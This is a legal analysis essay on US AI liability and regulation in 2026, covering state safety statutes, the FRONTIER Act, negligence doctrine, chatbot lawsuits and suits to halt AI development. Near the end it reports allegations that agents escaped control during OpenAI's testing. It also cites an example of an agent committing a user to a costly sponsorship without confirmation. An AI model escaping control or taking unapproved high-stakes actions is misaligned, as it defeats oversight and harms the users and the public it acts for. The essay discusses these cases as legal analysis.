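The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It is the first state AI law to require independent compliance audits (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a report by the publication Transformer that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, and that New York had dropped a similar audit requirement because of industry opposition.

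| Law | Takes effect | What a developer can be penalised for | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Breaking its own framework, failing to report, misleading statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE, as first passed | Replaced by the amended act | Creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, among other breaches | $10 million, then $30 million |
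| New York RAISE, as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | As in California, and failing to have an audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state's Attorney General enforces these provisions in every case, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under them.

Each year, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor it has no financial ties to. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. If the company has departed materially from its duties, the auditor's report must describe and explain the departure and give the rationale. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

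This makes broken promises much easier to find, but the auditor checks only compliance, not whether the promises were good enough. A framework that commits the company to test for cyberattacks "where appropriate" leaves the auditor with little to check.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would only partly close this gap. Its licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough, not only whether the companies kept their promises. But the bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access, answer its reports or publish them, and not for having inadequate safeguards. After an evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A company that truthfully answers that it will do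 very little has met this duty, unless later regulations make some corrections compulsory. Apart from the government's emergency power to suspend a model, the bill relies on bad publicity to enforce its strictest standard, that safeguards be good enough.

If passed, the bill would also stop states from enforcing new substantive duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, displacing much of the three state laws. Generally applicable law would survive, but limited review would depend mostly on what Congress and the Commerce Department required.

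### When an honest statement still breaks the law

All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. As in the FRONTIER Act, a statement is exempt only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose a company announces that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts to misuse a model for attacks on power grids. The figure is wrong because engineers measured it on last year's attacks, which the monitoring had already learned to recognise. The executives who approved the announcement believed the figure, so they acted in good faith, but a court must still decide whether a sensible company would have relied on that measurement. It will hear experts on how to test monitoring, much as it would in a negligence case.

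A company could therefore release a badly tested model without breaking these statutes, provided it followed its framework. It would break them if it then described the tests carelessly, but not if it admitted that testing was limited. This is a sensible result for a transparency law, because outsiders can protect themselves better when they know how little testing a model has had. Large developers can't avoid the issue by staying silent, because their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments.

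California added the exception late. A State Assembly committee analysis lists it among amendments that limited the ban on false statements. Without it, a careful company that published an honest error could have owed a penalty. The exception requires reasonable care, although the legislature could have required only honesty.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, bans only inaccurate statements that a developer makes "knowingly". The Attorney General would have to prove that the company knew its 95% figure was wrong, so a company that was merely careless would not violate the ban. The good-faith exception would almost never apply, because a company that knew the figure was wrong could hardly claim to have published it in good faith. The state laws do not require proof of knowledge, and they do not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable. Courts often place that burden on the party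 relying on an exception, in which case the developer would have to produce its testing records.

### Bills that would write the limit into law

None of these laws bars an ordinary negligence suit. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have barred such suits for the largest disasters. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a transparency report when the model came out. It could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by certain EU requirements or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

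Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so this standard would be somewhat stricter on developers than a pure test of bad faith. A chief executive who honestly believes that the company has the right to take a serious, known risk may be reckless without being dishonest. In other ways the bill was very generous to developers. The protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the company had to follow it only before release. The company could therefore have switched off the promised monitoring a month after release and kept its protection, unless that decision was itself reckless.

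The bill also protected developers only against claims for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The clinic could still have sued for negligence over its stolen records, but if the same careless release had led to the deaths of 100 patients, their families could not have sued. A legislature might defend this by arguing that a single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, but the families would then bear the loss without having been asked to accept it.

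Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. OpenAI had testified for the bill, but in May 2026, according to Miller, it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection and had backed the bill for the sake of consistent safety rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

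Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators, not developers. If a model that an evaluator had assessed led to a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator for death or serious physical injury, but not for property losses, and only if wilful misconduct had caused the harm. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An evaluator that had followed the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

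The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires a wrongful purpose, knowledge that the act has no legal or factual justification, and disregard of a risk so great that harm will very probably outweigh benefit. An evaluator who knows that the rules require a study of the raw test logs, but reads only the developer's summary to save time and then signs, consciously disregards a known duty. That would count as bad faith under the Delaware cases, but it is probably not wilful misconduct, because saving time is hard to describe as a wrongful purpose.

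Evaluators would, however, face strict review from their licensing authority. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if it found that models the evaluator had verified did not meet the required level of safety, unless the evaluator showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Honest effort alone would not be enough to keep the licence. This combination is easier to defend than SB 3444 because a specialist regulator would still judge the quality of the work, even though the courts would have lost most of their power to do so.

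### How courts infer bad faith

Executives rarely write down an improper purpose. Courts usually infer one from what people knew, how they acted and whether their explanations hold up.

A warning is useful evidence only if it reached the person who made the decision. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. An executive who has received these reports can't easily claim ignorance. But receiving a warning and rejecting it is not in itself bad faith, so the clinic would need evidence of something more, such as an instruction to the safety team to stop sending memos until after launch.

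Pretext means giving a false reason to hide the real one. The clinic's chief executive wrote that monitoring would catch the attacks. If an engineer had told him that morning that the monitoring did not yet work on this agent, his reply would begin to look like a cover for another reason, perhaps a promise to investors about the launch date. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing*, an employment case from 2000, the US Supreme Court held that a jury may infer an unlawful motive from proof that an employer's explanation was false. The same logic applies when a developer says it closed a customer's account for safety while its managers discuss how to slow a competitor.

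California's SB 53 makes pretext easier to prove when a company punishes a whistleblower. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 does not shift the burden of proof this way for release decisions, so a plaintiff who alleges that one was made in bad faith would normally have to prove the motive.

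Departures from normal procedure can also suggest an improper purpose, as the Supreme Court noted in *Arlington Heights*, a 1977 zoning case. If a safety panel reviewed six of a company's releases in a row but not the seventh, a court will want to know why. The company may have a good answer, for instance that the seventh was a minor update. If the company has published a framework, the court can use it as the baseline for normal procedure. The framework also gives the Attorney General a simpler case, because breaking it violates SB 53 whatever the motive.

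Altered records are often the most damaging evidence. If a manager lowers a model's risk rating after learning that the higher one would delay the launch, and no new test supports the change, a jury may conclude that the manager knew the first rating was right. Ordinary editing can look similar, so the dates and earlier drafts matter. Federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, but not the emails and chat messages in which people discuss their reasons.

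Illinois's audits may help expose pretext. If a company tells an auditor that it skipped a test for lack of staff, and tells a court two years later that the test was scientifically worthless, the contradiction is evidence of pretext. The auditor's report will often be the first record of the company's reasons not written with a lawsuit in mind.

### Careless decisions and vague promises

A test of bad faith or breach of statute would not catch a sincere but careless executive, even with perfect evidence. Such an executive might read a one-page summary of the safety tests, ask no questions, believe that the model is safe and approve it. If the framework requires only that leadership "review" the results, the executive has complied. Without an improper purpose or a breach of statute, the decision would survive limited review, however many people the model later harmed. Only a duty to become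 informed, like the one in *Van Gorkom*, would cover this conduct, and none of the three state laws creates one.

Letting companies write their own frameworks also rewards vague drafting. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of attack testing by outsiders before it releases an agent, but completes 150. A second promises testing "proportionate to the risk" and does ten hours. The first has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. The second can argue that ten hours was proportionate, and a court that defers to its judgment of risk will probably agree. The law would then punish the safer company, and lawyers will advise clients to write like the second developer. Annual audits strengthen this incentive because auditors find more deviations from precise promises.

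Developers can also change their promises. Under SB 53, a company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act sets no standard for the justification beyond its ban on misleading statements. A developer could relax a testing rule on Monday, release a model under the relaxed rule on Tuesday, and disclose the change three weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that the published version still bound the company on Tuesday, but the act's text does not settle the point. Anthropic revised its policy repeatedly in 2026, which suggests that the question could matter in practice.

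Legislatures can deal with vagueness without asking judges whether a model is safe. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill required each safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A minimum number of hours for outside testing, for example, would catch the second developer. Regulators would still have to work out in advance which tests matter for models whose abilities may surprise even their developers.

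## The case for requiring reasonable care

In a negligence case, a court asks after someone is harmed what a careful developer would have done with the information it had, so nobody has to list the right tests in advance. On this view, a developer owes ordinary care to everyone its release might foreseeably injure, whatever its motives. An executive who sincerely approved a model after reading a one-page summary would probably fall short of this standard, even though they did not act in bad faith. Makers of cars, drugs and ladders already work under the same rule, so its supporters think limited review is the exception that needs justifying.

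### What the clinic would have to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. If criminals used the company's agent to steal a clinic's records, as in the example, the clinic's claim could fail on any of these elements.

Duty is difficult to establish because criminals committed the theft. US courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime unless the defendant foreseeably made it easier. Here the safety team's memo had warned of this kind of attack. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators failed to secure their plants. They argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their models.

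The memo also helps the clinic prove breach, but causation is harder to prove. The clinic must show that the tests would have revealed the weakness and that the company would then have fixed it. If the thieves could have done the same with a rival's model, the company has a good defence. Courts compensate injuries and damaged property more readily than purely financial losses, so the clinic might struggle to recover what it spent notifying patients.

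*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. The company therefore could not avoid liability just by blaming the agent.

Product liability law allows two more kinds of claim. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff challenges the product rather than the company's conduct. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, so the evidence is much like that in a negligence case. California also allows a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that a proper warning about a danger would have prevented the harm. That could help a parent who would have taken a chatbot away from a child after a warning, but a warning would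 not have deterred the thieves who stole from the clinic.

The company might reply that no other developer tests for attacks on small organisations, but custom is only evidence of care and rarely decides the case. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats caught in a storm without working radio receivers. Tugs commonly sailed without them, but as Kierans and colleagues explain, the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If custom were conclusive, the companies in an industry could lower their legal duties by all being careless. That would be easy for frontier developers, who are few and can read one another's published frameworks.

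Obeying a statute usually doesn't prove that a defendant took reasonable care either, but breaking one can establish much of the plaintiff's case. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a breach counts as negligence, or at least raises a presumption of it, if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Victims of a catastrophe might use this argument against a developer that had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The clinic probably could not, because SB 53 is aimed at much larger losses.

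### A release decision in numbers

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, later expressed the weighing of precautions as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, he wrote that a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm.

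Suppose a developer can release a model today or spend another month on its safeguards. The delay would cost $120 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, but it would cut the chance that the model causes a $50 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.4 percentage points, multiplied by $50 billion, gives an expected saving of $200 million. Because the saving exceeds the cost, reasonable care requires the delay.

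Suppose also that the model's total benefits, before subtracting any harm, are worth $1 billion.

| | Release today | Release in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1,000 million | $880 million |
| Chance of the disaster | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $250 million | $50 million |
| Benefits minus expected harm | $750 million | $830 million |

A reviewer who asks only whether benefits exceed risk would approve releasing today, since the $1 billion benefit is four times the expected harm. The FRONTIER Act's standard of reasonable safety seems to be a similar test, since it requires expected benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk, so the release might satisfy it. The release also passes a bad-faith test if the chief executive honestly believes that launching today is right.

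The answers differ because the benefit test compares releasing the model with never releasing it, so a very useful model can pass even if it carries risks that a month's work would remove. A negligence court compares today's release with a more careful one, which would leave society $80 million better off. A reviewer checking for bad faith looks only at what the executive believed and intended.

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. If a second month cost another $120 million and cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would reduce expected harm by only $25 million, and the developer could go ahead without being negligent. The burden in the formula also includes harm that a delay would cause to others. If a month without the model exposed hospitals to another $100 million in thefts, the burden would rise to $220 million, and reasonable care would no longer require even the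 first month.

This conclusion depends on the 0.4-point reduction in probability, which nobody can measure. The delay is worth its cost only if the reduction exceeds 0.24 points. With no past AI catastrophes to estimate from, one competent expert could put the reduction at 0.1 points, for a saving of $50 million, and another at 1 point, for a saving of $500 million. The plaintiff normally bears the burden of proof and should lose on evidence this imprecise. But hindsight may lead a jury that has just heard about the disaster to find for the plaintiff.

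The method works much better for cheap precautions. A test that costs $200,000 is worth running if it lowers the chance of the same disaster by at least 0.0004 points, so experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may still agree on whether to run it. The case for a duty of reasonable care is therefore strongest when an executive skipped a two-day test or left a memo unread, and much weaker when the question is whether a company should have delayed a launch for a month.

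Victims must usually also show that the developer's negligence more likely than not caused their harm. In the example, they can, because the delay would have prevented four out of five of the disasters that an immediate release could cause. Suppose instead that a delay costing $80 million would have cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. Skipping it was negligent because it would have saved an expected $100 million, but it would have prevented only two out of five disasters. The victims would therefore lose, and the developer would pay nothing for a careless decision. Some courts award partial damages for the lost chance of avoiding harm, mainly in medical cases.

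### What courts have decided about chatbots

One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay from the free speech group FIRE. Many of the best-known cases concern suicides after long conversations with a chatbot.

The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that, if her allegations were true, the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and was in a position to control that risk, so it owed a duty to take precautions. Under this reasoning, the duty covers the decision to release the app.

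The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let Garcia's claims against Google proceed, including one for aiding and abetting that would have required proof of what Google actually knew.

Commentators disagree about how much this settled. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, calls the ruling a "complete game-changer" that treated the model as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the product question as still open. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal blogger Eric Goldman thought early wins like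 this might give plaintiffs "false hope". The cautious readings are safer because the ruling took Garcia's allegations as true and does not bind other courts.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Unless the deal fell through, no court will decide whether Character.AI was defective or caused the death. A settlement sets no precedent and is not a finding of fault.

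The family of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If the family can prove this, it will be strong evidence of breach, because a company can usually extend a precaution it already owns at little cost.

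*Raine* is now one of twelve cases coordinated before a single California court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the first eight complaints rely on negligence per se, citing California's ban on deliberately aiding suicide. Coordination does not decide whether any claim is sound. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists whether ChatGPT is a product among the main disputes still ahead. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service". Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October.

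A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge let the estate's suit continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death because the two suits involve different questions about causation (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026)).

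The suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University matter more for the clinic, because there too a user attacked strangers. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that it isn't liable for criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling on duty in these suits would bear directly on the clinic's claim.

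Developers also have a serious free speech argument. FIRE relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product and liability could silence authors. FIRE argues that the threat is greater for AI developers, who cannot read every answer before a user sees it and might block whole subjects to be safe. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms but much weaker for an agent that breaks into a clinic's computers, and FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently to systems that act.

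The closest cases that have reached verdicts concern social media. In March 2026, state courts in California and New Mexico found prominent companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)). The verdicts suggest that plaintiffs can win cases over harms caused by software, though a platform that carries other people's posts raises different questions from a model that generates text itself.

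### Which standard of care

The malpractice standard that Choi (2024) proposes in *AI Malpractice* would give developers more discretion than ordinary negligence does. In malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers, the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from customary practice, not whether the custom was reasonable. Choi reserves this treatment for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. He doubts that AI work yet meets the last condition, so he prefers strict liability for the near term, followed by malpractice rules where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they come to agree.

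Choi's case for strict liability weakens as more people come to depend on AI, but the malpractice standard, which judges defendants by their profession's customs, is a poor fit for frontier development because about a dozen competing companies set the customs. Medical customs come from many thousands of practitioners, not from the few defendants a patient might sue. Under a customary care standard, the tugboat owners would have won, and the clinic would lose if none of the AI companies tested for attacks on small organisations.

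Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Some versions would drop even the need to prove a defect. In the numerical example, a developer that must pay for any disaster expects to pay $250 million in damages if it launches today. If it waits, it expects to lose at most $170 million, made up of $50 million in damages and up to $120 million from the delay. It will therefore wait, and no judge has to estimate a probability. The best argument for limited review is that judges know too little about models. That argument does not count against strict liability and may even favour it. The main objection to strict liability is that fear of liability may keep useful models off the market, and this objection is stronger when even careful developers must pay.

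Legislators are considering stricter liability too. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as products and require their providers to ensure that using them does not injure users. It had passed neither house by 10 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). Around the end of September, US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

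Kierans and colleagues would expand the duty of care for models that pose systemic risks. Hand's formula already requires some of this extra care, because a loss ten times as large justifies ten times the spending on precautions. Their more important change is to require auditing and monitoring from the earliest stages of development, because a model can cause harm before its release if it escapes control or someone steals it. They also argue that voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already has some legal force because courts can use it to decide what reasonable practice is.

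Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for systems that act on a user's behalf. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Under this standard, an agent must get confirmation before any high-risk act, such as a large payment or an irreversible action. It must also show how uncertain its recommendations are and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals. The company must keep tamper-evident logs. If an agent stops pursuing the user's goals altogether, which Yao calls autonomous drift, the developer would be strictly liable.

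A judge can check whether a product has these features without being an expert in machine learning. Missing logs would count against the company that controlled them, which partly answers the worry that liability discourages companies from keeping records. But Yao designed the standard mainly for agents that stray from their users' wishes. A confirmation prompt would not have stopped the clinic's thief, who wanted the agent to steal the records. For deliberate misuse, a court would still have to ask whether the developer should have released the agent at all and, if so, to whom.

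### Harms that no company could pay for

Damages deter least when the possible disaster is largest, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If the company in the numerical example were worth $20 billion, that would be the most it could lose in the $50 billion disaster, so the delay would save it an expected $80 million. If it bore the whole $120 million cost of waiting, it would do better to launch at once, even if it knew that a court would later find it negligent. Only a company with more than $30 billion to lose would choose the delay out of self-interest.

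Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would charge roughly $200 million less after the delay, so waiting would again pay. But few insurers would accept a risk that size. The nuclear industry had the same problem, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Kierans and colleagues describe as capping liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims are paid quickly up to the cap, but they or taxpayers bear any loss above it. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety documentation. Illinois's stalled SB 3444 offered developers protection without creating a fund for victims.

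These limits are a reason to add regulation to negligence law for the largest risks, but not to prefer limited review, under which an honest but careless developer would pay nothing. A large developer could easily pay for the clinic's records, and most accidents will cost closer to that amount than to $50 billion.

Damages also come too late for people who have died. Supporters answer that the prospect of paying them makes companies careful before harm occurs. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. An agent has no money to lose, so the threat of damages has to deter the company behind it, whose staff can guard only against harms they foresee.

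A court can sometimes act before harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, and the danger came from one known person. A plaintiff seeking to stop a release, or development itself, as some have asked courts to do, would have to prove a danger from people no one can yet identify.

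## Lawsuits that ask courts to halt AI development

In the autumn of 2026, several plaintiffs asked state courts to restrict how AI companies develop models, including models that nobody outside the companies has used. They argue that courts don't need a new AI statute because laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances already let them stop dangerous conduct in any industry. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, asks the court to "apply existing law".

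### What the plaintiffs want

Florida's case began as a dispute about ChatGPT. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued on 1 June after prosecutors read the chat logs of the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. His office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

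On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction lasting until the case ends. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. His other five requests concern ChatGPT itself, and include making OpenAI keep Florida's minors off the service and stop misrepresenting its safety. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, arguing that one count relied on a federal children's privacy law, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

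On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance. They mostly want money and changes to the chatbot, but Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also describes demands that would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Those demands have little connection with the harm to children that dominates the suits. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

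Four nonprofits made the broadest request on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction against building or deploying systems more capable than each company's current best, and a ban on AI systems that direct AI research autonomously (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*).

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only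 27. He asks the court to end the allegedly unlawful practices, make the defendants give up the profits from them, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The suit targets how OpenAI tests models and could succeed without a general freeze on AI development.

No court has ruled on the merits of any of these suits, so it is unsettled whether training an unreleased model can be a public nuisance, whether consumer law covers a model not yet on sale, and whether a private group can sue over a disaster that has not happened. The damages suits over chatbots, by contrast, concern products already in use.

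### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The nonprofits and Bonta both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can use it to sue over violations of other laws. The nonprofits allege a violation of public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that a company "proposes to engage in", so a plaintiff can sue before the harm occurs. Private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction or the return of their money, but not damages.

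Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. Bonta argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

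Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to companies that make products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court refused to order gun makers to redesign their products because it saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the judiciary. In the most recent example, New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, on top of a $375 million penalty, according to Tom's Hardware.

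Nuisance law fits the July attack better than it fits a chatbot's bad advice, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and cannot blame a criminal customer. Nuisance law fits less well when the model does not exist yet.

These suits also reveal a weakness in the definition of limited review. A court that could consider only bad faith and breach of statute could still have to weigh a training run's dangers against its value, because consumer protection acts and California's nuisance law are statutes. The ban on unreasonable risk that New York withdrew would have required the same weighing. To avoid this, defenders of limited review would have to count only statutes that set definite duties.

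California courts may also abstain from an unfair competition case if the requested order would make them do an agency's work or settle complex economic policy. A request to freeze AI development at five companies is an obvious candidate for abstention. Bonta's complaint about the monitoring of tests is closer to what courts ordinarily handle.

### Who may sue

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having suffered any loss. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, a requirement that voters added in 2004.

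The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with harms that the companies' models could cause, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members cope with an insurer's policy, though money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. A children's safety group that has advised families about existing chatbots may therefore be able to sue. But its loss comes from models already on the market, while the injunction would restrict later ones, and the companies will surely object to that mismatch. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

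### Winning an order before trial

In March 2025, a federal judge refused Elon Musk's request for a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. She set out the usual US test for such orders, which NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* describes. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not later repair. The balance of hardships must also favour them, and the order must serve the public interest.

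Florida's courts normally apply a similar test. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that he does not have to meet most of it, because a state enforcing a statute that expressly provides for injunctions has to show only a substantial likelihood of success. His argument has support in cases such as *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), in which a Florida appeals court presumed irreparable harm when a government was enforcing its police power.

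Even so, Uthmeier's strongest claims do not support his widest request. If OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop deceiving them, but that does not mean the judge can stop it from training a new model. Florida's act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines through activities such as advertising, offering and providing goods or services. Training a model that OpenAI has not yet offered to anyone is hard to fit into that definition. Uthmeier could rely on negligence instead, which does not require trade or commerce, but he may then have to prove irreparable harm, which his claims under the act let him avoid.

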